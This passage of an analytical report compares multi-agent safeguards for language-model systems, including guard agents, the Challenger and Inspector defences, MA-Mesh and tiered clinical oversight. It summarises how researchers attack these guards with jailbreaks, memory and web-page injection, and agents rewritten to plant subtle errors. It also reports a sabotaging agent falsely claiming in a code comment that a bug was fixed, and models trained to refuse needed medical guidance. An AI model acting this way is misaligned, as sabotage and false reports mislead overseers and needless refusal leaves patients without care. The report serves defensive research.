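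Ordinary code makes the final comparison, so the outcome is reliable as long as the model has filled in the lists correctly. A model that reasons in words alone can wrongly conclude that a rule allows a request. Xiang and colleagues describe a case in which answering a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not open. A model prompted to act as guard added that database to the nurse's permitted list and let the request through.

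The researchers built two test sets. One has 316 requests to a hospital agent from physicians, nurses and administrators, of which 162 break the access rules. The other has 200 tasks for a web-browsing agent, half of which break one of six rules, such as the rule that users must have a driving licence to rent a car. Neither test included attacks on the guard, and the rule-breaking users simply asked for things they weren't entitled to.

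All figures are percentages. The results use GPT-4 as the underlying model, except for Llama Guard, which is itself a model. The shares of allowed requests that were refused were calculated from the precision and recall that Xiang and colleagues published.

| Safeguard | Hospital: violations caught | Hospital: allowed requests refused | Hospital: allowed requests done correctly | Web: violations caught | Web: allowed requests refused | Web: allowed requests done correctly |
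|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3.1 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | 90.7 | 29.2 | 3.2 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 prompted as guard | 100 | 5.2 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 0 | 100 |
| GuardAgent | 97.5 | 0 | 100 | 80.0 | 0 | 100 |

Llama Guard missed nearly every violation, but it was trained on categories such as violence and sexual content, which don't cover a nurse opening the wrong database. The prompted GPT-4 came closer to GuardAgent. On the hospital tasks, GPT-4 caught every violation but wrongly refused 8 allowed requests, while GuardAgent missed 4 violations and wrongly refused none, so GPT-4 made 308 correct decisions and GuardAgent made 312. GuardAgent's lead was larger on the web tasks, where it made 180 correct decisions out of 200 and GPT-4 made 165.

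Xiang and colleagues say that GuardAgent never affects the working agent's performance, and they report 100% task accuracy in every setting. This can't be right, because their definition counts a wrongly refused request as a failure and some allowed requests were refused. The table in this report therefore gives the prompted GPT-4 94.8% on the hospital tasks instead of 100%. GuardAgent itself refused no allowed requests when it ran on GPT-4, but it refused 14 of the 100 allowed web tasks when it ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

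GuardAgent's check also takes considerable time, which Xiang and colleagues found to be about as long as the working agent needs for the task.

### Rules inside the agent or outside it

The row for rules in the agent's own prompt directly compares an integrated design with a separate one. The researchers wrote the same rules that GuardAgent enforced into the working agent's instructions and told it to refuse requests that broke them. The hospital agent then completed 5 of its 154 allowed requests correctly.

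Wrong refusals explain less than a third of that loss. The agent refused 45 of the allowed requests, accepted the other 109, and got 104 of those wrong. The added text therefore seems to have disrupted its ordinary work. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the extra burden on an agent that already has a complicated job. An outside guard avoids this problem because it doesn't change the agent's instructions.

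The size of the gap may partly reflect how the tests were set up. The researchers kept only questions that the GPT-4 agent had answered correctly, so changing its prompt could only lower the score. On the full set of hospital questions, the agent gets about 53% right without any rules. They also tried only one version of the prompt per agent. With the same rules and Llama 3.3 70B as its model, the hospital agent completed 59.7% of its allowed requests, so the drop to 3.2% probably reflects a bad match between that prompt and GPT-4 rather than a general problem with integrated designs. Still, the integrated version also caught fewer violations than GuardAgent in both tests.

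A hospital could also enforce rules like these by setting permissions in the database itself, an option the experiment leaves out. The database would then block the agent from opening lab records on an administrator's behalf, without a language model having to notice the attempt. A guard made of agents is more useful when a rule depends on information found only in the request or the log.

Hu and Hooi's results suggest that the advantage of an outside check over a model's check on itself may shrink as models improve. One of their baselines is a self-reminder, in which the answering model reviews its earlier answers and adds safety notes to its own prompt. With the small Qwen2.5 7B model, the average attack success rate was 25.2% with the self-reminder and 13.7% with AutoDefense. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the rates were 5.9% and 5.2%, and the self-reminder lowered the exam and mathematics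 scores less than AutoDefense did.

### What formal rules change

GuardAgent writes a new program for every request. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does more of the work in advance. It reads policy documents, such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act, and uses GPT-4o to extract rules and translate them into formal logic. It splits vague rules into statements that a computer can mark true or false, merges duplicates, and groups the rules by the action they restrict. So when the working agent is about to delete something, ShieldAgent checks only the rules on deletion.

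Rules extracted automatically are sometimes wrong, so each rule r has a weight θ_r, which the system learns from labelled examples. ShieldAgent compares two cases, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't, with everything else unchanged. The probability of each case is

P(case) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of θ_r over all the rules that the case satisfies),

where Z scales the probabilities. ShieldAgent allows the action if P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε, where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets.

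The server in the log-file example might have a rule of weight 2 against deleting customer records. If a deletion would break only that rule, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1, the case with the deletion gets a probability of 0.12 and the case without it gets 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below a tolerance of, say, −0.1, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the rule were doubtful and had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05, and the rule couldn't block the deletion by itself.

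Chen and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent on six kinds of site. They produced the unsafe runs with two published attack methods, one that tampers with the agent's memory and another that tampers with the web page. Both attacks targeted the web agent and did not adapt to the guard. Averaged over the two attacks, ShieldAgent judged about 91% of runs correctly, GuardAgent 83% and a directly prompted GPT-4o 75%. Their false positive rates were 4.8%, 12.5% and 7.1% respectively. GuardAgent's clean record on its own tests with GPT-4 therefore did not carry over to this harder test.

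The weights seem to matter. Another baseline used GPT-4o to check each rule in turn and flagged the run if any rule appeared broken. It was nearly as accurate as GuardAgent but raised false alarms on 16.6% of safe runs. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that had been broken, compared with about 63% for GuardAgent, which makes its decisions easier to audit. It took about 32 seconds per run, half as long as GuardAgent but five times as long as the single prompt.

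### Later pipelines of guard agents

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two simple arrangements. In one, a coordinator agent reads the user's message and either refuses it or forwards it to the model. In the other, a guard agent checks the model's answer before release. They used 55 fixed attacks and two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B. Attacks succeeded in 55 of 200 runs without a defence and in none of 200 runs with one.

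Half of those defended runs used a plain rule-based filter, which also stopped every attack. This is unsurprising, because Hossain and colleagues built the filter from patterns in the same collection of attacks, but it means the agents showed no advantage over the filter. The researchers say that harmless requests still worked but give no false positive rate. They leave open how well the defences would work against attackers who adapt to them.

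*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, April 2025) describes a system with four roles. An orchestrator classifies whether a request looks safe, a responder answers it, and an evaluator checks the request and answer together. If the evaluator flags a problem, the request returns to the orchestrator, which can send it to a deflector that issues a refusal.

Unusually, an automatic optimiser chooses the agents' instructions. It tries different wordings and examples for an agent, scores each version on labelled requests and keeps what works. It tunes each agent separately, and in the jailbreak experiments it tuned only the orchestrator and the evaluator. In a related test, the system had to withhold hazardous knowledge. With Llama 3 8B and the same number of agents, tuning raised the share of restricted questions that the system flagged from 74.0% to 97.9%. It also raised the share of general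 knowledge questions flagged by mistake from 5.4% to 8.3%.

AegisLLM stopped jailbreaks about as well as Llama Guard 3 but refused fewer harmless prompts. On a benchmark score where lower is safer, the unprotected model had 0.078, Llama Guard 0.039 and AegisLLM 0.038. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, AegisLLM refused 7.9% and Llama Guard 13.9%, compared with 7.1% for the unprotected model. Adding a reminder to the user's prompt gave the best score on attacks, 0.015, but made the model refuse 55.7% of those harmless prompts. The attacks were fixed, and Cai and colleagues had tuned the agents on samples from the same two benchmarks, so the results probably overstate how well AegisLLM works.

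The newest of these filters gets much of its effectiveness from a library of known attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses an input agent that compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and summaries of published attack methods, and an output agent that compares the answer with known harmful answers. When the output agent catches something the input agent missed, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the library. When the library started empty, the system's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of 90 attacks.

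With a full library, GuardrailAgent detected 94.0% of more than 1,400 jailbreak attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. The input agent alone caught 92.0%, so the second agent added 2 percentage points. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 and two other old chatbots because their own protection is weak, so the results give little indication of how much the filter would add to a current model. Some of the attack methods revise their prompts in response to the chatbot, but not in response to the guard. GuardrailAgent caught between 70% and 77% of the attempts from one of these methods, well below its average.

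### Which systems change core behaviour

In tests, AutoDefense, GuardrailAgent, AegisLLM and the pipelines of Hossain and colleagues only blocked, and gave no feedback to the chatbot behind them. AegisLLM and GuardrailAgent learn, but this improves only the filter. GuardAgent also only blocked in its tests, but it names the rule that a request broke, and the agent doing the task could use that information.

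Chen and colleagues attached several guards to a working web agent, checked each step and returned the guard's explanation so that the agent could adjust. They measured how often the agent followed the site's policies in the tasks it completed. Averaged over the six kinds of site, compliance was 45.4% without a guard, 48.3% with a prompted GPT-4o, 54.2% with GuardAgent and 63.5% with ShieldAgent. The largest gain was on GitLab, a code-sharing site, where ShieldAgent raised compliance from 22.8% to 50.7%.

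This is the best evidence among these systems that an outside checker can make a working agent behave better. However, the measure leaves out tasks that the agent failed to complete, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many there were. Suppose the agent alone completes 100 tasks, about 45 of them within policy. A guard that only stopped 28 or 29 of the tasks that broke policy would also raise compliance to 63.5%, without the agent doing anything differently. The explanations probably helped, since the agent received them at each step, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with ShieldAgent, more than a third of the completed tasks broke a policy.

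Hu and Hooi's own system changes the answering model's instructions. When a jailbreak succeeds, a reflection agent writes and stores a rule describing the attack method. If a later request resembles that method, a second agent decides whether the model should refuse, answer within limits or answer freely, and adds that decision to the model's instructions before the model responds. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, average attack success fell to 0.3%, and most of the successes came in the first batch of 20 requests, before the system had any rules. Hu and Hooi also report that the system withstood an attack designed to evade rule matching. It is the only one of these systems tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

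So the model writes fewer harmful answers in the first place, although it has mainly learned when to refuse. The rules stay in the system's memory, but they aren't enough without the agents. When Hu and Hooi removed the deciding agent and gave two smaller models the matching rules only as reminders, the models complied with the jailbreaks again.

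## Challenger and Inspector: correcting errors from faulty agents

In GuardAgent's tests, a separate guard did better than rules in the working agent's own prompt. *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison for correcting mistakes, with a much closer result. Its integrated defence, the Challenger, is an instruction to every working agent to question what the others send. Its dedicated defence, the Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts each message, checks it and rewrites it if it contains errors. PsySafe's police agent inspired the Inspector, but could only comment on messages that the others had already read.

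### How the researchers made agents fail

In the main tests, one agent at a time was faulty, and the others didn't know. Huang and colleagues created the faults in two ways. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions so that it appears to do its usual job but introduces subtle errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before they reach the others. This gives researchers more control, because they can set the share of messages altered and the share of lines altered in each. When AutoInject changed a fifth of the lines in one out of five messages, a team called Self-collaboration solved 68.3% of programming problems, compared with 40.9% when it changed a fifth of the lines in every message. AutoInject never altered the final result, so the team always had a chance to recover.

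The study covered six systems, each with one of three structures. In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next. Examples are Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and MetaGPT, which imitates a software company. In a flat system, the agents exchange messages without a leader. In Camel, for example, a "user" agent gives instructions to an "assistant" agent and asks for corrections. A hierarchical system adds a leading agent, such as the judge in a debate. The tasks were 164 Python problems, 50 maths questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

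The table gives average scores out of 100 across the tasks. The last column averages the loss over both models and both kinds of fault.

| Structure | GPT-3.5: no fault | GPT-3.5: AutoTransform | GPT-3.5: AutoInject | GPT-4o: no fault | GPT-4o: AutoTransform | GPT-4o: AutoInject | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
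| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues think that hierarchical systems lost the least because the leading agent sees several versions of an answer and can pick a good one. But the systems also used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. A better model didn't always help. Under AutoTransform, linear systems lost 37 points with GPT-4o but only 17 with GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make subtle errors.

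Scores fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Even so, ordinary teamwork corrected many of the errors. AutoTransform cut a single GPT-3.5 agent's score on the programming problems from 58.4% to 3.9%, while the average for teams fell from 64.7% to 44.9%. Conventional software also helped Self-collaboration, which uses a compiler to check that code runs. Injected syntax errors lowered its score only from 76.2% to 75.6%, while logic errors, which a compiler doesn't detect, lowered it to 40.9%.

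### A wrong line of code

One of the programming problems is to write a function that reads a list of deposits and withdrawals and returns "True" if the balance ever falls below zero. For deposits of 1 and 2 followed by a withdrawal of 4, the balance goes from 1 to 3 to −1, so the answer should be "True". The faulty version runs normally but returns "False" when the balance goes negative, so it never reports an overdraft.

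Huang and colleagues published a conversation in which another agent noticed a bug in this code. The faulty agent sent back the same wrong instruction and claimed in a comment beside it that the bug was corrected. The other agent approved it, so the error remained. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the comment, because the system detected the error when the code had no comments.

With the Challenger, an agent that receives code must first judge whether it contains deliberate errors, answering "safe" or "unsafe". If a tester answers "unsafe", it can ask the coder for a new version. This works only if the tester recognises the error and the coder fixes it, and a coder instructed to make mistakes is less likely to fix them.

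The Inspector is an extra agent that receives the code before the tester does. It reads the conversation, changes "False" to "True" and passes the corrected code on. It doesn't need the coder's cooperation, but the coder's instructions stay the same, so the next message may contain another error. With both defences, the tester can still catch an error that the Inspector misses.

### How much each defence recovered

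Huang and colleagues tested the defences on one linear system and one flat system, using GPT-3.5 and the programming problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved. The Camel results appear in a revised version of the study.

| System and fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
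| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The abstract of *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, the version published in 2025, highlights a recovery of up to 96.4%. This figure comes from Self-collaboration under AutoTransform with both defences:

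share recovered = (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%.

The Inspector alone recovered 94.5% in the same test, so adding the Challenger solved only one more problem out of 164. Combining them helped more in Camel, where the two together recovered 55% of the loss under AutoTransform and 59% under AutoInject, while each alone recovered between 31% and 45%. Huang and colleagues write more cautiously in their conference slides that the defences "can recover partial performance".

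Neither defence was consistently better. In Self-collaboration, the Inspector did better under AutoTransform and the Challenger did better under AutoInject. In Camel, the results were reversed. The gaps were at most 4.3 points, or seven problems, and could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which defence suits which fault. On this evidence, telling the existing agents to check one another worked about as well as adding an agent to do the checking.

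The defences also had little effect on performance without faults, changing scores by at most 1.6 points in either direction. This is somewhat surprising for the Challenger, because its prompt includes a warning to every agent that the team has a saboteur, which was false in those runs.

Later tests on other models favour the Inspector. *INFA-Guard* compared the two defences on two models and five datasets, covering prompt injection, poisoned memory and misuse of tools. The Inspector had the lower attack success rate in eight of the ten comparisons. The Challenger did worse than no defence in four comparisons, and the Inspector did worse than no defence in one. With GPT-4o-mini on common-sense questions, attack success was 59.3% without a defence, 45.9% with the Challenger and 26.9% with the Inspector. With the larger Qwen3-235B on the same questions, neither defence helped much, as attack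 success was 79.3% without a defence and still above 70% with either one.

The combination also recovered much less accuracy on newer models when Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tested it on general knowledge questions with some agents in each team arguing for a wrong answer. The combination raised accuracy by 25.3 points with GPT-3.5, but by only 4.5 with GPT-5-Nano and 3.0 with Qwen-Plus. More could have been recovered on the newer models, since the paper's own method gained 24.3 points with GPT-5-Nano and 12.3 with Qwen-Plus. That method corrects individual sentences and also excludes suspected agents from the final vote.

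A checker can be faulty too. In AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems, injecting errors into the solver's messages cut accuracy on the maths questions from 28% to 20%. Injecting errors into both the solver's and the critic's messages cut it to 14%. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector.

### Better work is not refusal of harmful work

All of these scores measure whether the team gets an ordinary task right. The Inspector's instructions mention "unsafe behaviors", but the programming problems contain nothing harmful to refuse, so a team that would write flawless malware on request could still score well. The results for the Challenger and the Inspector show that agents can repair one another's work, which is useful when a mistake would itself cause harm, such as deleting customer records. The tests don't cover whether the team would refuse a dangerous request, and the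 ranking of structures may not hold for such requests.

The tests also score only final answers, so they don't show whether the faulty agent made fewer errors over time. Neither defence changes that agent's instructions. Any improvement in core behaviour comes from the other agents, which check messages more closely under the Challenger and receive better messages under the Inspector.

### Replacing the faulty agent

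*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) goes further by replacing agents that keep failing. Every message passes through checkers attached to the working agents, and each checker judges the message by what its own agent needs. If an architect agent designs a website, for example, the back-end developer's checker looks for data formats, while the front-end developer's looks for page elements.

A checker that finds a problem sends feedback, and the agent tries again. If the agent keeps failing or doesn't respond in time, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised role description. The replacement receives the original inputs but not its predecessor's history, so old errors don't carry over. In the overdraft example, the meta-agent would eventually replace a coder that kept sending the same wrong line.

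Lee and colleagues used the Challenger and Inspector together as their main baseline. They ran both systems with GPT-4.1 mini on four benchmarks, of which two cover building software, one covers using tools and one covers graduate-level science. The table gives average accuracy across the four, in per cent.

| Fault | Challenger and Inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 58.8 |
| Agents stop working | 15.1 | 54.2 |
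| Garbled instructions | 26.2 | 51.8 |
| Garbled messages | 32.7 | 53.0 |
| All three | 5.4 | 50.3 |

MA-Mesh averaged 52.3% across the four fault conditions, and the older combination averaged 19.8%. Part of this gap reflects faults that the older defences weren't designed for, such as an agent that stops sending messages and so leaves the Inspector nothing to correct.

MA-Mesh also designs its own team by default, whereas the baseline used existing teams. But MA-Mesh's advantage remained when Lee and colleagues applied it to MetaGPT, the team the baseline used for software. On programs with graphical interfaces, when agents stopped working, MetaGPT scored 7.4% alone, 4.5% with the Challenger and Inspector, and 66.9% with MA-Mesh. With garbled messages, which the Inspector can try to repair, the scores were 22.6%, 47.4% and 59.1%.

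Lee and colleagues measured what replacement adds by switching off parts of MA-Mesh. On web development with garbled instructions, the full system scored 53.1%, compared with 14.8% with feedback but no replacement and 1.6% with neither. Feedback alone doesn't help much here because an agent that tries again is still working from garbled instructions. However, Lee and colleagues attached each fault to a particular agent, so replacing that agent may have removed the cause. A fault in something the whole team shares, such as a corrupted document, could also affect the replacement.

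Restarting an agent that had stopped achieved much of the same benefit. Scores with a restart were 46.0% on web development, compared with 54.0% for MA-Mesh, and 68.0% on graphical programs, compared with 71.1%. Restarting was much less effective when a prompt injection had caused the stall, because the hostile text was still there. In that case, web development scores were 13.4% with a restart and 57.5% with MA-Mesh.

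Most of these faults are cruder than the ones Huang and colleagues used, since an agent whose instructions have lost 60% of their words is easy to notice. In a separate test, a malicious agent tampered with role descriptions, tasks or outputs to mislead the team. Average accuracy on the two software benchmarks was 52.5% with MA-Mesh and 7.5% with the Challenger and Inspector. This test is closer to sabotage, but it included no harmful requests, and Lee and colleagues again measured whether the software worked.

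The older defences also raised more false alarms. On the tool-use benchmark with garbled messages, they flagged 99% of the affected agents, but only about a third of the agents they flagged were affected. MA-Mesh flagged 92% of the affected agents, and about half of the agents it flagged were affected. In the cost comparison, the Challenger and Inspector accounted for $0.155 of the $0.204 in model fees, while MA-Mesh's checking accounted for $0.055 of $0.170.

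Replacing a faulty agent might also produce a more lasting improvement than correcting its errors. A new agent with a sound role description could keep working well with the checkers switched off, whereas a faulty coder would start passing on its errors again. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

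## Clinical advice: tiered review and second-opinion agents

The programming tests of the Challenger and the Inspector measured whether a team did good work, not whether it would refuse to do harm. In medicine, the two are hard to separate, because a model that leaves out an urgent blood test can harm a patient as badly as one that recommends the wrong drug. A filter that passes or blocks text can block the drug recommendation but can't add the missing test, so extra agents have to make medical advice safer mainly by improving the answers.

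### Harm from leaving care out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts both kinds of mistake. The figures here come from its mid-2026 version. It uses 100 real consultations in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, with 4,249 actions across all cases.

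Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer orders a urine test, prescribes a standard antibiotic and tells the patient when to come back. Recommending opioids or an emergency room visit would count against it. An error counts as severe only if all the raters judged it severe.

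Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a severe error, and over 80% of severe errors were omissions. A filter that removed every harmful recommendation would have left these omissions in place. Blocking everything would have been worse than using any of the models, because recommending nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. The share of omissions may be somewhat overstated, since the automatic grader can overlook an action that a model implied but didn't state.

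The benchmark's main score weights each action by the harm at stake (1 for mild, 8 for moderate, 24 for severe) and combines two shares. Precision is the weighted share of a model's recommendations that the experts judged appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case calls for three actions with weights of 24, 8 and 1, and a model recommends the first and third, with nothing harmful. Precision is 100%, recall is 25/33, or 76%, and F1 is 86%. A filter has nothing to remove from this answer, but a reviewer that noticed the missing action could raise the score to 100%. An answer with a severe error gets zero for the case. The score also penalises very long answers, so a model can't do well by listing every possible test.

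Safety measures themselves cause some omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark of clinical omissions, points out that if training heavily penalises dangerous content and barely penalises silence, a model learns to favour refusal. In its motivating example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral, a difference that lack of knowledge can't explain.

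Automated judges often miss omission harm. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which discusses the same benchmark, reports that a standard language-model judge detected no omission harm in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful. A safety agent prompted to look for dangerous content could easily miss the same harm and approve an unhelpful refusal.

### How Tiered Agentic Oversight handles a case

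*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models a team of agents on the way a hospital passes difficult cases from nurse to physician to specialist. If a doctor asks whether a patient with kidney disease can start a new painkiller, a recruiting agent decides which experts the question needs, perhaps a general practitioner, a pharmacist and a kidney specialist. A routing agent then assigns each expert to one of three tiers according to the complexity and risk of the case. The first tier screens for obvious dangers, the second reviews the case in depth, and the third settles what the others could not. The tiers hold at most three, two and one agents respectively. All the agents are general-purpose language models with different instructions and no special medical training.

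Each agent reports four items:

- a risk level (low, medium, high or critical)
- its confidence in that assessment, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning, in words
- a flag that says whether the case should go to a higher tier

Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns and reach a joint view on escalation. If η_i is 1 when agent i raises its flag, and η_consensus is 1 when the tier's joint view favours escalation, the rule is

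case moves up if (any η_i = 1 or η_consensus = 1) and the next tier accepts it.

A single pharmacist agent can therefore start an escalation, even if the general practitioner agent sees no problem. But the kidney specialist agent in the next tier can decline the case after discussing it with the lower tier and send it back with feedback. The rule sets no threshold for risk or confidence, so an agent could rate a case as critical without flagging it for escalation, although its instructions tell it to escalate high-risk cases. The system also can't add agents once the review has started, so a request to escalate fails if the routing agent assigned none to the tier above.

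At the end, a decision agent reads every opinion, the joint views and summaries of the discussions, along with a few worked examples. It weighs the opinions and discussions rather than taking an average, and writes a final risk level, an explanation and a recommendation.

The team produces the answer itself and reviews it as part of that process, whereas GuardAgent supervises a separate working agent. The decision agent can therefore add a precaution that only the pharmacist raised, which a filter can't do.

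### Separate agents or separate roles?

Kim and colleagues compared the tiers with ten other methods. The table shows the tiers and four of the others, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. In the "several roles" version, a single model gets one prompt to imagine all three tiers and their discussions. In the debate, five agents argue about the answer. AutoDefense is the group of agents that passes a chatbot's answer or replaces it with a refusal. Higher scores are better in every column.

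| Method | Red-teaming | Health safety questions | Triage | Image attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain model | 48.5 | 90.8 | 53.2 | 84.7 |
| One model, several roles | 57.9 | 87.0 | 55.1 | 89.2 |
| Debate | 60.6 | 86.0 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| AutoDefense | 44.4 | 85.4 | 57.1 | 76.4 |
| Tiered Agentic Oversight | 64.6 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 90.3 |

The red-teaming score is the percentage of appropriate answers to medical prompts written to expose a model's failures. The health safety and triage questions are multiple choice, and in the triage questions the model has to choose the option that fits a given ethical principle. The last column covers health questions paired with images designed to draw out unsafe advice.

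Asking one model to play all the roles produced much of the tiers' gain over the plain model on some tests, but little or none of it on others. On red-teaming, role-playing gained 9.4 points, or 58% of the tiers' 16.1-point gain. It gained 4.5 of the 5.6 points on image attacks, but only 1.9 of the 8.8 on triage. On the health safety questions, it lowered the score by 3.8 points, while the tiers raised it by 1.2.

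The rest doesn't necessarily come from having separate agents. The tiers also use many more model calls, and the decision agent is given worked examples, which the published role-playing prompt lacks. Giving the plain model three examples raised its scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points on these four tests. Some of the tiers' lead may also be due to chance. Kim and colleagues report a spread of ±3.84 for the tiers' red-teaming score and ±2.55 for the debate's, which is large relative to a 4-point lead. The triage dataset has only 62 scenarios, so the 6.9-point lead over role-playing amounts to about four scenarios.

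AutoDefense's score of 44.4 on red-teaming is weak evidence that filtering makes medical answers worse. In the image results, AutoDefense resisted 76.4% of attacks, compared with 84.7% for the plain model. A filter that only replaces some answers with refusals can't cause more attacks to succeed, so the version in this experiment probably produced its own answers or differed from the plain model in some other way.

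Another weakness of the red-teaming test is that its grader, an older model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, counted an answer as appropriate if it found no problem of safety, accuracy or privacy. Given the *IatroBench* result, such a judge might not notice when an answer leaves out needed care. The score doesn't show whether the tiers gave fuller advice or merely more cautious advice.

A fifth test, MedSafetyBench, uses unethical medical requests, and its results are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe the score as a measure of harmfulness from 1 to 5, with lower scores being safer, but they mark the tiers' 4.85, the highest of all eleven methods, as the best result. The plain model scored 4.42. It would be surprising if a 2025 model were that harmful, so higher scores probably mean safer responses. If the description is right, the tiers were the least safe method.

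### Which tiers do the work

Kim and colleagues tested each tier's contribution on MedSafetyBench, whose scale is uncertain, by removing the agents from one tier at a time. Performance fell most without the first tier, less without the second and least without the third. They conclude that the first tier is critical because it handles a large share of the cases. But the first tier had three agents and the third had only one, so the number of agents removed may explain part of the difference.

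The researchers also tested versions in which every agent had the instructions of a single tier. The full system outperformed every one of these versions by more than 3.2%. The worst version made every agent a senior consultant, whose job is to resolve difficult cases using other people's opinions. Here, too, the full system had only a slight advantage over one model playing all the roles.

Another test varied which models worked in which tier. With the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it, the system was nearly as safe as with the strongest model in every tier. The reverse arrangement was less safe, although it is the obvious way to save money because cheaper models do the screening and the strongest handles only the hard cases. A weak first tier may fail to flag a hard case, which then never reaches the strong model at the top.

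Kim and colleagues also planted agents that played down risks and resisted escalation. The tiered system held up better than two other medical teams, but safety still fell as the share of these agents grew.

Six doctors then reviewed how the system had handled 20 triage scenarios. With their feedback added, its correct decisions rose from 8 (40%) to 12 (60%). The doctors agreed moderately on whether each case had needed human oversight (reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They showed no agreement on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10), so their confidence ratings don't establish whether the tiers made these cases safer.

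Requests for human oversight often came from agents that reported high confidence. Agents reporting confidence above 0.90 made these requests mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. A system that escalated only when its agents reported low confidence would have missed these cases.

### Three kinds of AI team

Wu and colleagues tested second opinions more directly, on the NOHARM cases, where a missing recommendation lowers the score. They set up three kinds of team. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a serial chain, a second model revises the first model's answer. In a parallel team, several models answer independently and another combines their answers. Each later model sees everything the earlier ones received and wrote.

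Teaming improved the general-purpose models' performance, but not in every arrangement. When Wu and colleagues held the final model and team size constant, reviewing another model's work beat self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Which model came last mattered more, and the three highest-scoring teams all ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that combining models without regard to their order or strength can produce worse results than using one model.

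This is to be expected when the reviewer writes the final answer, since a strong reviewer can add a test that the first model forgot, and a weak one can delete a test that the first model was right to include. Kim and colleagues instead got their best value from putting the strongest model first, but their first tier handles many cases without escalation, whereas every answer in a NOHARM chain passes through the last model. In both designs, the strongest model is most useful where it affects the most answers.

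The 2.6-point average gain combines results from weak and strong final models, so it doesn't isolate the value of a fresh perspective. A weak final model may do better with another model's draft simply because that draft is better than its own. For a strong final model, the other drafts are usually weaker, so a gain there would be more convincing evidence that different models identify different things.

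Developers can also, more simply, prompt the models for complete answers. Wu and colleagues used a prompt with an example that encouraged full recommendations, and the general-purpose models improved without a reviewer, but the clinical tools got worse. PsySafe lacked such a control for its doctor agent, and the NOHARM result suggests that these controls are worth running, since a better prompt may provide part of the benefit of a reviewer. Neither the reviewer nor the prompt improves the underlying model, so if an operator removes the reviewer, the system returns the model's first drafts again.

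A second opinion is also useful only if the recipient acts on it. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians NOHARM cases, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without. Access improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations that the model had made, and they still scored below many of the models working alone. If they had adopted all the recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it. On average, those who consulted the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it. A reviewer agent that only comments could be ignored in the same way. One that rewrites the answer avoids this risk, but its own mistakes go straight to the patient.

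### Errors that author and reviewer share

A reviewer can only correct an omission that it notices. The number that remains is

omissions left = omissions in the draft × share of them that the reviewer also misses.

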